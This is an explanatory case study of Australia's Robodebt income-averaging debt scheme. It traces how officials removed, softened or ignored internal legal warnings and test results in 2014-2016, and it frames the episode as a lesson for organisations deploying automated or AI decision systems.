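# Why Institutions Ignored Internal Warnings About Automated Welfare Decisions, and What AI Deployers Can Learn

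## How automated debt decisions worked and who could warn about them

Under the scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government used an automated income calculation to claim money back from current and former welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. The calculation had no legal basis and was often wrong, and the government eventually refunded or cancelled the debts based on it. In the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, which overlapped with Robodebt, the tax authority demanded large repayments from parents, many of whom had done nothing wrong. In both countries, people inside the responsible agencies warned early on that the decisions were unsound, but the agencies kept making them.

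An internal warning is information, inside an organisation or sent to it, that a system it runs is wrong, unlawful or harmful. It can be an argument, such as a lawyer's opinion, or an error signal, meaning a measurable sign that decisions are wrong, such as a failed test or a high rate of reversals on appeal. Organisations seldom have to publish what they did with such warnings, but public inquiries into Robodebt obtained emails, draft legal advice and sworn testimony. This record makes Robodebt a useful case for any deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an automated or AI system on people, whether or not it built the system.

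### The scale of the scheme

The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits under the name Centrelink and is now Services Australia, built and ran the Robodebt scheme. The fullest account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry under Catherine Holmes that reported in July 2023. According to its chronology, DHS began a pilot in April 2015, and the government stopped using averaged income as the sole basis for a debt in November 2019. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a Services Australia guide for its own staff, lists four official names that the scheme had over time. The best known is the Online Compliance Intervention (OCI), the first online version, which opened to a limited group in July 2016. That September, DHS expanded from around 1,000 recipients in the last stage of the limited release to 20,000 notifications a week.

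According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), DHS set out to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from the three tax years 2010-11 to 2012-13. Later budget updates added the next five years, to 2017-18. The government expected the package that contained the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from the scheme itself. In 2020 it agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and write off A$1.751 billion in debts.

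The 381,000 are people who had already paid something. Counts of everyone affected vary. The New Daily (2023) reported 433,000, quoting the minister Bill Shorten, while the Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* put the number of victims at more than 500,000.

### From a year's income to a debt

The calculation ran as follows.

1. DHS obtained from the Australian Taxation Office the income that each employer had reported for a person in a tax year, which in Australia runs from July to June.
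2. Software compared that figure with the income the person had declared to DHS, fortnight by fortnight, while on benefit.
3. Where the two differed, DHS wrote to the person and told them to go online and explain the gap.
4. If the person did not respond, could not explain the gap or simply agreed with the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly across the fortnights of the period. This is income averaging. Over a full year it means dividing by 26.
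5. Wherever the averaged amount was more than the person could earn before losing benefit, the system inferred an overpayment, and DHS raised a debt.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the report of a later investigation into six people involved in the scheme, describes the averaging as happening before the letter was sent, as part of finding the discrepancy. In both accounts, the yearly figure became proof of a debt once the recipient failed to disprove it.

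Disproving a debt was hard. The debts went back as much as five years, while the department's website, at least at the start, advised people to keep payslips for six months. DHS sent letters to whatever address it had on file, even for people who had left the benefit system years before. It deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. Some recipients logged on and confirmed the employer's yearly total because it was correct, with no warning that DHS would then average it to calculate a debt. A Senate committee concluded in the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* that the department had largely outsourced to recipients the job of checking yearly income against fortnightly payments. By 27 January 2017, according to DHS's figures, 76 per cent of the people subject to the OCI (99,404 recipients) had debts based on averaging.

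To see how the method creates a false debt, suppose a single person without children earns $1,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of 2016-17, then loses the job. They spend the other 13 on Newstart Allowance, which was the main unemployment payment at the time, with no other income, and truthfully report that they earned nothing in those fortnights. The July 2016 edition of Services Australia's *A guide to Australian Government payments* gives the income test for that year: the first $104 of income a fortnight does not reduce the payment, each dollar from there to $254 reduces it by 50 cents, and each dollar above $254 reduces it by 60 cents.

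- Income reported by the employer: 13 × $1,000 = $13,000
- Averaged income: $13,000 ÷ 26 = $500 in every fortnight
- Reduction on the part between $104 and $254: $150 × 0.50 = $75.00
- Reduction on the part above $254: $246 × 0.60 = $147.60
- Supposed overpayment: $222.60 a fortnight, or $2,893.80 over 13 fortnights

The true debt is zero. DHS also added a 10 per cent penalty on debts, calling it a recovery fee. Here that would be another $289.38.

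The thresholds changed from year to year, so the same work history produced slightly different false debts. In the earliest years that Robodebt covered, they were $62 and $250. Klapdor's *Raising the allowance income free area* recorded those figures when the government announced an increase in its 2013-14 Budget. For 2015-16, the January 2016 edition of the Services Australia guide lists them as $102 and $252.

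| Tax year | Thresholds per fortnight | False debt per fortnight | False debt over 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010-11 to 2012-13 | $62 and $250 | $244.00 | $3,172.00 |
| 2015-16 | $102 and $252 | $223.80 | $2,909.40 |
| 2016-17 | $104 and $254 | $222.60 | $2,893.80 |

These sums leave out Working Credit, an allowance that people on benefits build up in fortnights with little or no income and can set against later earnings. Applying it would lower the figures, but the debt would still be false. The example also assumes that the employer gave the whole tax year as the period of employment. If the employer had given the actual dates, all the income would have fallen in the 13 working fortnights and no debt would have appeared. But employers were not required to give dates more precise than the financial year, and often didn't.

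Suppose a second person earned a steady $500 in all 26 fortnights, drew Newstart throughout and declared no income. The employer's figure is again $13,000, but this time the averaged amount is right, because the person was overpaid $222.60 a fortnight. The tax record is identical in both cases, so DHS could not have distinguished them from that record, however it processed the data.

Very few recipients resembled the steady earner, according to the social policy scholar Peter Whiteford, who analysed departmental data for the Royal Commission and summarised the results in The Conversation. Among recipients with earnings, income was stable over a financial year for under 3 per cent of those on youth payments, around 5 per cent of those on Newstart and on Austudy (a student payment), and between 5 and 10 per cent of those on parenting payments. Of those with variable income, more than 80 per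 cent had periods when it was over $200 a fortnight above or below their own average. Whiteford measured recipients in general, whereas DHS wrote to people with a mismatch in their records, but that selection seems unlikely to have favoured steady earners. Deanna Amato, whose court case later helped to end the scheme, had a history close to the worked example. She worked full-time for six months and then studied on Austudy, and her debt was calculated by averaging her wages over the whole year.

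### What the law required

Parliament tied benefits to fortnightly income because social security exists to support people while they are in need. A person who earns nothing in March needs help in March, whatever they earned the previous August. For youth allowance, income counts "in the fortnight in which it is first earned, derived or received", a rule the High Court of Australia examined in detail in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026). An overpayment is a debt only where the Social Security Act 1991 expressly makes it one, and the main provision applies when a person was not entitled to the money. To claim a debt, DHS therefore needed grounds for concluding that the person had too much income in the fortnight for which it had paid them.

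*Chaplin* concerned a casual grocery worker whose weekly payslips did not line up with his benefit fortnights, so officials could not always tell in which fortnight he had earned his wages. The court held that, for periods before a change in the law in December 2020, they had to count income they could not place in this way in the fortnight he received it. The case did not involve averaged tax data, but it showed that the law permitted a fallback when evidence ran short, and DHS officials later defended averaging in similar terms, as a "last resort". The resemblance is slight, because a payslip shows how much someone was paid and when, whereas a yearly total does not show the fortnight in which the money was earned or received.

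Averaging was lawful in some cases. Some provisions of the Act allowed a form of it in specified circumstances, and DHS had used it before 2015. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), officials had done so relatively rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other information suggesting the result would be reliable. If a recipient confirmed having earned the same wage all year, the average matched their actual earnings in each period. Under Robodebt, DHS continued to average income but no longer required supporting evidence.

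### A simple rule, applied to everyone

Robodebt matched records, issued letters, and calculated debts by division and subtraction. It used no machine learning and did not predict who had cheated. In 2015 DHS ran a pilot and a manual version with staff doing the work, and both already treated tax data as enough to establish a debt if the recipient did not answer. The faulty rule therefore predated the software. The software also had faults, such as counting the same wages twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name, but it would have produced the $2,893.80 even without them.

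Automation increased the number of decisions and reduced the checking behind each one. Before Robodebt, DHS had matched its records against tax data for years and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, chosen for the strongest signs of overpayment. They read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required payroll details from the employer. Under Robodebt, the department sent as many notifications in a week as it had reviewed files in a year, and the savings it expected depended on staff not being involved.

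The rule was simple enough that a lawyer could judge the method from a one-paragraph description, and a clerk with a set of payslips could check any result. Officials therefore could not excuse ignoring the warnings by saying the method was too hard to understand. Recipients had a harder time checking their debts because the notices did not explain how DHS had calculated the sum.

### Two departments

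Two departments shared responsibility for the scheme. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was in charge of welfare policy and law, and its officers had the expertise to tell whether a calculation method complied with the Act. DHS delivered the payments and recovered overpayments, and its compliance branch came up with Robodebt. Each department had its own minister, but the Minister for Social Services took the proposal to cabinet.

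DSS thus depended on DHS to learn what the system was doing, and DHS depended on DSS to learn whether it was lawful. They had arrangements for sharing this information. For example, DHS was supposed to refer tribunal decisions to DSS when they raised a significant error of law. In practice, the departments worked together less well than these arrangements intended. The Attorney-General's Department summary records that DHS was reluctant to share information about the proposal with DSS and sometimes dealt directly with the Social Services minister, bypassing the department that was meant to advise him. The tax office, which supplied the data, also had only a partial view. One of its officials told the Royal Commission that the office had taken no specific steps to assure itself that every use of the data was lawful under social security law, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt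 Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

### Where warnings came from

Lawyers could object first because they could check the proposal against the Act before DHS sent any letters. In-house lawyers at DSS did so in late 2014. But lawyers are limited as a source of warnings because they answer the question the client asks, based on the client's description of the facts, and the client decides what to do with the answer.

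Tests could show how often the method went wrong, which a legal opinion could not. An agency could easily take cases in which an officer had calculated the debt by hand from actual earnings, recalculate the debt from the average of the same income, and see how far the two answers differed. But someone had to run the test, and someone with authority had to look at the results.

Frontline staff saw individual files and heard from the people concerned, so they could recognise an absurd debt and often explain its cause. They were less able to prove that such debts were typical. DHS also limited what they could learn by instructing compliance officers to send recipients back to the website.

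Outside bodies were more independent, but they generally encountered the scheme only after people had received debts, and they relied on the departments for documents. These bodies included the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against debts; the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government bodies and can also open an investigation without a complaint; and welfare organisations such as the Australian Council of Social Service. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so a member who set aside an averaged debt had no easy way to share the reasoning with other recipients.

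### How a warning fails

A warning may go no further than the people who first hear it. DHS staff raised concerns about the system during 2016, but the department's briefings to its minister left those concerns out and reported record numbers of reviews. A decision-maker briefed this way can truthfully say they were not told about the concerns, but they may not have asked whether there were any.

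Officials may also change a warning before passing it on. They can soften the wording, remove the reason for an objection, or describe the proposal so that the objection no longer seems to apply. The proposal that went to cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging, so it gave ministers no reason to ask whether averaging was legal. This kind of failure leaves better evidence than silence does, because investigators can compare successive drafts. It is usually harder to establish whether the person who changed the words meant to mislead.

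Recipients can also discount a warning that reaches them intact. When tribunal members ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, DHS corrected the case before them but kept averaging income in others. Better reporting lines would not have helped, because the department already had the information.

The same warning can fail in more than one of these ways as it moves through an organisation. The substance of the DSS lawyers' objection reached DHS in January 2015. DHS officials read it and went ahead, and by March the proposal before cabinet did not mention it.

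## 2014 to 2015: the legal advice that did not reach the Australian cabinet

Robodebt began in the compliance branch of DHS, and the officials who first judged it lawful were not lawyers. On 23 June 2014 Jason Ryman, a director in the branch, wrote a minute proposing that DHS use yearly tax data to work out what people had been entitled to. He wrote that the legislation was "not a barrier", because section 1068-G8 of the Social Security Act 1991 allowed the department to average income. He saw departmental policy as the obstacle, because it allowed averaging only as a last resort, when DHS could not get information from the recipient or anyone else. Scott Britton, who ran the branch, approved the minute. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) used it, along with other documents, to reconstruct the proposal's history, in places hour by hour.

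Ryman had misread the Act, and his colleagues repeated the mistake. In October 2014 an officer in the branch collected the relevant provisions and again concluded that section 1068-G8 permitted averaging. She noted the fortnightly income rule but described it as "current policy", even though she cited the Act as its source. This mattered because officials can change a policy themselves but need Parliament to change an Act.

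The branch consulted DHS's own lawyers, but the lawyers' recorded comments concern accuracy rather than legality. In July 2014 one of them, John Barnett, worried that the debts would be inaccurate if DHS quoted specific amounts, and suggested referring only to a possible debt. Ryman objected that this "would appear to defeat the purpose". According to Tenille Collins, who worked on the proposal, the discussions ended in agreement that the risk of wrong debts already existed and that reviews and appeals addressed it.

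By December the branch had a draft New Policy Proposal (NPP), the document a department uses to ask cabinet to approve a budget measure. In its checklist, the drafters said that the legal risk had been assessed and that the measure did not require legislation. The NACC found no evidence that anyone had consulted a DHS lawyer about the draft or the checklist.

### What DSS concluded and did not pass on

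DHS had discussed the idea with DSS in October 2014. One DSS officer who attended meetings that month later testified to finding the idea laughable, and another said it was bad enough to make them want to swear. Neither told DHS this, and the DHS officials left encouraged and began counting the mismatches they could pursue.

Mark Jones, an assistant director at DSS, started asking for advice on 31 October. David Mason, from the branch responsible for means testing, replied on 7 November that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. The debts could therefore be wrong in law. Mason could not see how an official could validly decide the amount of a debt, or how the department would defend that decision in a tribunal or court when DHS could demand fortnightly figures from employers. He predicted that DSS would be unable to let an averaged debt reach a tribunal, and that officials would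 have to investigate fully whenever someone asked for a review.

Mason was a policy officer, so Jones also wanted an opinion from the department's lawyers. It did not arrive until 18 December, when Simon Jordan of the Public Law Branch sent a single sentence. He wrote that a debt derived from "smoothing", the word officials generally used for averaging, "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". The NACC calls this formal legal advice, but it was more cautious than Mason's email and gave no reasons. It also did not address section 1068-G8, and nothing in the NACC's chronology suggests that anyone put the DHS reading of that section to the DSS lawyers.

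DSS officials had made up their minds before hearing from Jordan. On 12 November Murray Kimber, a branch manager, had told colleagues that DSS would drop the idea, and that it would inform DHS once it had the final legal advice. The recipients of his message included Serena Wilson, who would soon be a deputy secretary, one of the department's most senior officials. The Christmas shutdown had apparently begun when the advice came, and nobody told DHS. At the end of 2014 DSS held two written opinions against averaging, while DHS held a draft cabinet proposal that ruled out any need for new law.

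### The objections reach DHS

Scott Morrison became Minister for Social Services on 23 December 2014. A week later Kathryn Campbell, the secretary of DHS (its most senior official), briefed him on the department, and he asked for options to strengthen the integrity of welfare payments. The compliance branch already had one in Ryman and Britton's work, which went up to Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible for business integrity. From January, Malisa Golightly, a deputy secretary under Campbell, closely supervised Withnell's drafting.

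Withnell described the method openly in his first draft of 9 January 2015. He wrote that recipients would see an assessment that used "an income smoothing methodology", and that the proposal would require DHS to stop attributing income to individual fortnights. On 15 January Golightly sent a revised version to the office of Marise Payne, the Minister for Human Services. It still described smoothing, and included a warning that the change would need a new policy and might need new legislation.

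DHS lawyers were working on the proposal in the same week, but the compliance branch had not asked them about averaging. Ryman had asked them three questions on 8 January. Two were about requiring people to respond online, and the third was whether DHS could apply an assessment automatically when someone failed to act. The lawyers answered only those questions on 14 January, so their advice could not settle whether the assessment itself was lawful.

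At DSS, Andrew Whitecross, then acting head of the social security policy group, collected the 2014 advice and wrote to Wilson on 16 January. He reported that the lawyers had confirmed that the method did not accord with social security law, and that the law would therefore not support the resulting debts. His "does not" was firmer than Jordan's "may not" and matched Mason's view. Wilson replied within the hour that she would go back to Golightly and tell Finn Pratt, the secretary of DSS. The NACC thinks she probably did tell him.

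DSS sent DHS its objections in writing on 20 January. In points inserted into the draft brief, DSS officers wrote that the proposal fundamentally changed how income was assessed and that neither current policy nor legislation supported it. They repeated the lawyers' conclusion in the stronger form Whitecross had given it. Catherine Halbert, the DSS group manager who sent the document to Withnell and a colleague, added that her department felt "particularly strongly" about this measure.

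The next morning Withnell forwarded the objections to Britton and one other manager, marked "DO NOT FORWARD". He had put the same words in the subject line of his own first draft on 9 January, so the instruction may have reflected his usual caution with ministerial papers. Even so, Ryman, who reported to Britton, was drafting a reply to the objections by lunchtime, and a day later Golightly circulated them herself. The NACC does not record anyone giving them at this stage to DHS's lawyers, who were trained to assess them.

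Ryman argued in his draft reply that averaging matched existing debt policy and that no legislation specified how to calculate a debt. He asked two colleagues, "Hand on heart time – any exposure?" Collins replied that she did not think there was. That afternoon the other colleague, Michelle Poel, reported that the debt policy team considered the question a matter for the team responsible for means testing. She answered "Pretty well" when Ryman asked whether the debt policy advice was therefore no longer relevant.

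On 22 January Poel drafted a question asking DHS's lawyers whether they knew of any impediment to applying smoothed income to people's records in the process the branch was proposing. This was close to the question the branch needed to ask. Twelve minutes after receiving the draft for approval, Ryman told her to hold off because he thought they were "very safe based on the policy advice" they already had.

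### What the redraft took out

Earlier that afternoon, Whitecross and Halbert had discussed the proposal by telephone with Withnell and another DHS official. By Whitecross's account, which no one contradicted, he told them that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and that DHS would still have to collect information on when people had received their income. He said averaging might help to identify discrepancies, but only for people who had been on benefits throughout the period covered by the tax data. He also said that small discrepancies were unlikely to be real misreporting, and that DHS should not count them as savings.

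According to Whitecross, Withnell did not dispute these points but answered that DHS lacked the staff to gather the information, and that excluding the doubtful cases would make the estimated savings of A$1.2 billion unachievable. Whitecross ended the call thinking he would not see the proposal again.

At 4.27 pm, less than three and a half hours after the call began, Withnell sent Golightly an amended description of the measure. He had removed every reference to averaging, to an "income smoothing methodology" and to a need for new law, but kept a statement that policy might have to change. He wrote in his covering note that he was trying to "tighten up and make clearer". DHS had not changed how it planned to calculate the debts, but a new reader of the proposal could no longer tell what DSS objected to.

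Golightly sent Campbell both versions that day. The one she sent at 3.59 pm still described smoothing, and she sent the new one at 5.37 pm. Campbell replied an hour later that the brief was looking "much more 'punchy'", and corrected a date.

DSS officers had read the old text, so the deletions did not mislead them when the new one arrived on 23 January. They had also found that a new law would have to authorise averaging for past years, which Whitecross thought "pretty fatal". DSS lawyers, consulted by telephone, doubted that such a law would withstand scrutiny. Kimber drafted a paragraph for the minister that repeated the objection in full, including the statement that current law did not support the proposal.

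That paragraph never reached the minister because DSS softened it. Golightly complained to Halbert about the force of the objections and asked why DSS could not simply say that the proposal required legislative amendment. Whitecross took Halbert's report of this conversation as a request to accommodate Golightly, and shortened the text. DHS received a comment that the approach "would involve legislative change", with a question about whether the change could apply retrospectively. Both versions were accurate, but the original would have given the minister a reason to stop by stating that the method had no support in law. In the shorter version, the minister could have seen the legislation as only another task for the department.

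Even the shorter comment led to some negotiation within DHS. Withnell suggested changing "would" to "may", or saying DSS had advised that legislation was needed. Golightly preferred the second option. That evening Britton sent Withnell the text of section 1068-G8, which he interpreted as supporting averaging.

### The minister signs

DSS heard nothing more about the proposal for about a month after this exchange, while DHS continued redrafting its brief alone. Golightly discussed the brief with Payne by telephone on 2 February. The only surviving record of the call is in Payne's notebook, where she asked what the government could do without legislating. On 4 February, DSS lawyers looked at the legal question again and referred colleagues to Jordan's December advice.

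On 12 February Golightly signed the finished brief, an Executive Minute asking Morrison to let DHS develop a package of measures. The NACC found no mention of averaging in the passages on the proposal. Page 2 contained a general statement that DHS could carry out the work under existing arrangements and that policy and legislative changes would strengthen it, but page 10 included DSS's advice that this particular measure would need new legislation.

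It is disputed what Morrison could have learned about the method from the minute. The Royal Commission concluded that the wording contemplated averaging and that he understood this. The NACC quotes that finding but did not adopt it. The minute included DSS's view that the law would have to change, but omitted that DSS had described the calculation as unlawful and that its officers doubted whether a new law could reach back to the years in question.

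Morrison signed on 20 February, agreeing that the package be developed and that DHS keep working with DSS on possible policy and legislative changes. His office returned the first 11 pages, including the one with the DSS advice, and Withnell sent them, marked "NOT TO BE FORWARDED", to four managers. On 25 February Britton told Ryman they had until 2 March to prepare the NPP.

### An assurance that nothing would change

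Around the same day, Golightly told Wilson that Morrison wanted the measure to go ahead without new legislation. Morrison later denied saying this, and the NACC believed him because no official who testified to the NACC had heard him say it. The NACC thought the idea more likely came from a general understanding among senior public servants that the government disliked taking bills to a Senate that might reject them. Wilson consulted Kimber, who went over the 2014 advice with her again. Wilson then gave Golightly what she called the DSS "bottom line", that officials could not change how they calculated income without new legislation.

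On the morning of 27 February Withnell and Britton went to see Kimber and his superior, Paul McBride, at DSS. Withnell described a revised proposal that would digitise the existing manual process and leave the assessment of income unchanged. He later admitted telling them that it would not use averaging to calculate debts, and McBride confirmed this. Britton did not recall hearing it and said it would have surprised him, because he had always understood averaging to be the essence of the proposal. The NACC found that Withnell meant to mislead the two DSS officers.

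Back at DHS, Ryman amended the NPP on Withnell's instructions. He deleted the sentence that described the averaging and replaced it with a statement that the new approach "will not change how income is assessed" or how overpayments are calculated. He recorded in the checklist that the measure needed no legislation. He had finished by 1.37 pm, about four hours after the meeting at DSS began.

DHS and DSS could read the new sentence in opposite ways. Wilson took it to mean that DHS had accepted her position and would keep investigating cases by hand before raising debts. Ryman and Britton believed that DHS had always averaged income as a last resort, and that averaging the income of people who failed to answer a letter would therefore change nothing in principle. Their reading left out the investigation that officers used to carry out before averaging. But it may explain how officials could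 put the sentence in a cabinet document without all of them thinking it was false.

DHS had not costed the scheme that Wilson thought it was proposing, as the savings estimates still assumed the system would average the income of anyone who did not respond. DHS had told colleagues in November it could investigate about 30,000 cases a year by hand. At that rate, the 866,857 cases in the NPP would have taken almost 29 years. Whitecross knew from the January call that DHS did not have the staff, and Wilson sent him the draft NPP on 4 March. An official who compared the number of cases with the promise to keep the existing process would have had good reason to ask how DHS planned to handle them all that way.

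Some DSS officers remained suspicious. On 2 March Anthony Barford, a policy manager, noted that the "no" in the legislation box did not match his understanding. His team asked the lawyers for urgent advice, explaining that some of the assumptions behind their earlier advice had changed. David Hertzberg, the lawyer who took the request, called the deadline "ridiculous". He worked mainly from the Executive Minute and the new NPP, and DHS had removed the explanation of averaging from both. On 4 March he advised that the package as a whole would clearly need at least some legislative amendments. On income matching, according to Barford's summary, DSS was unsure whether the law allowed officials to treat matched data as the primary evidence of a person's income.

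DSS tried three times that week to get this concern to the people drafting the NPP:

- An email of 3 March, addressed to Ryman, said that DSS was waiting for legal advice and might need to understand better how DHS would operate within existing law. The DHS budget team did not pass it on until 6 March.
- On 4 March Jones asked the DSS budget team to tell Ryman that the checklist should mention a possible need for legislation. Ryman does not seem to have received the message.
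- On 5 March Kimber wrote directly to Britton that the NPP needed to indicate that legislative amendments "will be required". Britton acknowledged the email, but DHS did not make the change.

On 6 March Britton received another legal opinion, this one from the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's central legal service. It found that the package needed no legislation to authorise the spending. The opinion addressed whether the government could constitutionally spend money on running the measure, not how DHS could calculate a debt. Ryman testified that he understood the difference, though the NACC thought that he and Britton might have misread the opinion. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that every NPP treat the two questions separately.

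Wilson had seen none of the March correspondence. By her account, she discussed the proposal with Kimber around 6 March and was satisfied by the "will not change" sentence, the checklist and what she took to be an assurance from Golightly. Kimber could not recall the conversation. After that DSS stopped pressing the point. On 24 March it sent DHS a checklist of possible legislative changes, in which its officers raised no legal obstacle to income matching, and Ryman concluded that DSS now agreed with him.

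### The conditions in which officials wrote the proposal

The proposal was hard to correct because of its projected savings. In November, Withnell had predicted that they would approach A$1 billion over four years. By January the estimate was A$1.2 billion, more than enough to pay for every other measure in the brief. Any of the changes Whitecross suggested would have reduced the number of cases or required more staff, so DHS could not both address the legal objection and keep the savings estimate it had given ministers.

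Time was also short. Golightly sent Campbell one draft of the January brief after 1 am. DHS then had five days to turn Morrison's approval into a costed NPP, and Britton told his directors that the timetable was "unprecedented". Campbell received the costing at 8.36 pm on 9 March and cleared it 46 minutes later. The next day the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet asked for the NPP to be no longer than three pages plus the checklist, which left little room to explain a calculation.

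According to the Attorney-General's Department, Holmes's preface to the Royal Commission's report remarked on how far public servants went to oblige ministers in search of savings. Witnesses at the later investigation spoke more of pressure from within DHS. Many described Golightly as a controlling manager who bullied subordinates and whom few dared to contradict, although several also considered her honest. Withnell said he was exhausted by early 2015, and he and Britton described their division as a place where careers ended. These witnesses were speaking ten years after the events, some were defending their own conduct, and Golightly was not among them. However, the emails independently support the NACC's finding that none of the four DHS officials most involved properly understood the fortnightly income rule.

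Relations between the departments made it less likely that anyone would correct the misunderstanding. On 22 October 2014 Campbell and Pratt had signed an agreement that their departments would share information and work "seamlessly together". Five days later Britton sent DSS an analysis of the unreviewed tax matches. Within five minutes Withnell rebuked him, complaining that "now we have given away control of it", and Britton withdrew the email. DSS had also kept its poor opinion of the idea to itself for months.

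Officials also settled important points in conversations that nobody minuted. Accounts of what Golightly and Wilson agreed in late February, and of what Withnell told DSS on the 27th, depend largely on memory. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had so little direct evidence that it had to rely heavily on emails and briefs, which are less useful where officials preferred to talk by phone.

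### One of 51 proposals

On 25 March 2015, the proposal went to the Expenditure Review Committee, the cabinet committee that decides on budget measures. It was one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio alone. In the six to eight weeks before a budget, the committee met constantly, for four to six hours at a time. Its members worked mainly from a Department of Finance summary, known as a green brief, and seldom looked closely at the proposals attached to it.

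Payne and Morrison both attended. Each had earlier received a paper containing something that the committee's version left out.

| Document | Minister or body that received it | Method of calculating debts | Need for new law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief of 15 January | Payne | Income smoothed over the period of employment | Possible |
| Executive Minute of 12 February | Morrison | No mention of averaging | Needed, according to DSS |
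| NPP of 25 March | Expenditure Review Committee | No change from existing practice | None |

Payne could have seen that the NPP misdescribed the method only if she remembered it from a January draft. Morrison had been advised a month earlier that the measure needed legislation, and he could have noticed that this advice had disappeared. He testified that he relied on the green brief, and the inquiries came to different conclusions about whether that was good enough. The other ministers had no earlier version of the NPP to compare it with. On the afternoon before the meeting, Campbell received talking points for the two ministers that did not mention averaging or new law.

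The officials who could have supplied the missing information worked in two departments. Pratt, who had probably heard of the legal objection in January, likely attended part of the meeting. Wilson knew the 2014 advice but believed DHS had removed the reason for it. Withnell, who helped brief Payne that morning, knew both the advice and the method. The committee approved the measure on the understanding that it needed no new law.

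### After the approval

DHS started work on a pilot in April. On 24 April Danny Scott, an officer working on it, emailed Emma Kate McGuirk, who directed means-test policy at DHS. He explained how the department would average the income of anyone who did not respond, and his account was clearer than anything the committee had read. McGuirk replied on 1 May that she supported the plan, provided that recipients had the chance to declare their income for each fortnight and that averaging was the last resort. The pilot team recorded her support in its minutes under an item on legal advice and policy. DHS now had internal approval for averaging, but it had not consulted the DSS lawyers who had objected to the method.

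DSS could still have found out about the averaging. At a joint meeting on 25 August 2015, DHS said it aimed to calculate debts automatically and planned 450,000 interventions in the second year. The minutes include an action item for Britton to take McBride and Kimber through the project. It seems he never did, and the NACC considers it likely that the two men remained unaware of the averaging. On 26 August, Collins's draft report on the pilot, which made the use of averaging obvious, went to Ryman, but DHS does not appear to have shared it with DSS. Christian Porter replaced Morrison as Minister for Social Services in September, and his incoming brief did not mention averaging either.

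## 2014 to 2016: test results and staff complaints

DHS had numerical evidence against averaging before it sent the proposal to any minister. In 2014 it compared debts calculated by averaging with those staff calculated manually, and just over 95 per cent of the averaged debts differed from the manual amounts. In its summary of the Royal Commission's report, the Attorney-General's Department adds that work up to that point had shown averaging to be overwhelmingly inaccurate.

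The summary covers the comparison in one sentence. It does not give the number of debts, how DHS chose them, the purpose of the exercise or who saw the result. It also leaves out whether the averaged debts were too high or too low, and by how much.

The result is still plausible, because an average reliably matches fortnightly earnings only when income is steady, and Whiteford found that few recipients had steady income. Parliament had encouraged irregular work. Since 1980 it had amended social security law more than 20 times to get recipients into part-time and casual jobs, Whiteford noted in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

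The summary does not connect the comparison to any decision, so the reason it did not stop the proposal can only be inferred. Ryman and Britton believed that averaging satisfied the fortnightly rule because it produced a notional fortnightly income. Their branch also relied on reviews and appeals to deal with wrong debts. On that reasoning, no error rate would have counted against the proposal, because recipients were supposed to correct the errors.

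Some people in the branch wanted more testing. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) collects the objections that public servants raised. In 2014, Collins had reservations about putting the proposal forward without testing it with "policy, legal or external stakeholders". Ryman shared these reservations but felt he had no time.

### What the 95 per cent does not show

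A debt that differs from the manual figure may still be a real debt. The table uses the 2016-17 thresholds to compare the earlier examples of the half-year worker and the steady earner with a third person, who drew Newstart all year, earned $800 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the rest, and declared none of it. As before, the calculations leave out Working Credit and the 10 per cent penalty.

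| Person | True debt | Averaged debt | Different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked for half the year, then claimed Newstart and reported honestly | $0 | $2,893.80 | Yes |
| On Newstart all year, earned $800 in 13 fortnights, declared nothing | $5,233.80 | $4,227.60 | Yes |
| On Newstart all year, earned $500 every fortnight, declared nothing | $5,787.60 | $5,787.60 | No |

The first two people would both count towards the 95 per cent, although one owed nothing and the other owed about $1,000 more than the averaged figure. Averaging understates the second person's debt because the income test takes a larger share of high earnings, and averaging spreads those earnings evenly across fortnights. A debt wrong by a dollar would also count as different.

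Services Australia later found errors in both directions when it recalculated debts affected by income apportionment, a related practice in which officials spread a wage payment over more than one benefit fortnight. According to figures released through the freedom-of-information site Right to Know, staff had completed six recalculations at that stage. Three debts fell, by an average of $210.59, and three rose, by an average of $93.29. Six cases are too few to show how common either outcome was.

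Manual figures can be wrong too. Services Australia checked 506 recalculations from this work and found 62 per cent of them accurate, according to another document on Right to Know. Some of these calculations were very difficult (the longest of the first six took six and a half hours), so the rate may not apply to the 2014 comparison. But staff mistakes could have caused some of the differences DHS found in 2014.

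The 95 per cent figure therefore does not mean that 95 per cent of people owed nothing, but it gave DHS a strong reason to find out how many averaged debts were too high, and by how much, before sending any.

### What the pilot measured

DHS ran the pilot in two phases, with 1,000 recipients and then 1,600, to test how well the process worked when staff carried it out. DHS was still building the online system at the time. The Attorney-General's Department dates the pilot to May and June 2015, while the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme counts from April, when preparations were under way.

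About 60 per cent of the recipients did not respond when DHS tried to contact them, far more than officials had assumed in the budget process. This was a warning of possible errors, because DHS averaged the income of people who did not respond. A higher non-response rate meant that more debts would be calculated without anyone checking actual earnings. But non-response also made cases quicker to finish, so a manager counting completed reviews had little reason to worry about it.

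DHS started the manual version of the scheme on 1 July 2015, eight weeks before Collins sent Ryman her draft report on the pilot's results. DHS's use of averaging rose dramatically once the manual version began. The Royal Commission thought officials were too intent on meeting the 1 July start date to examine the basis of the scheme.

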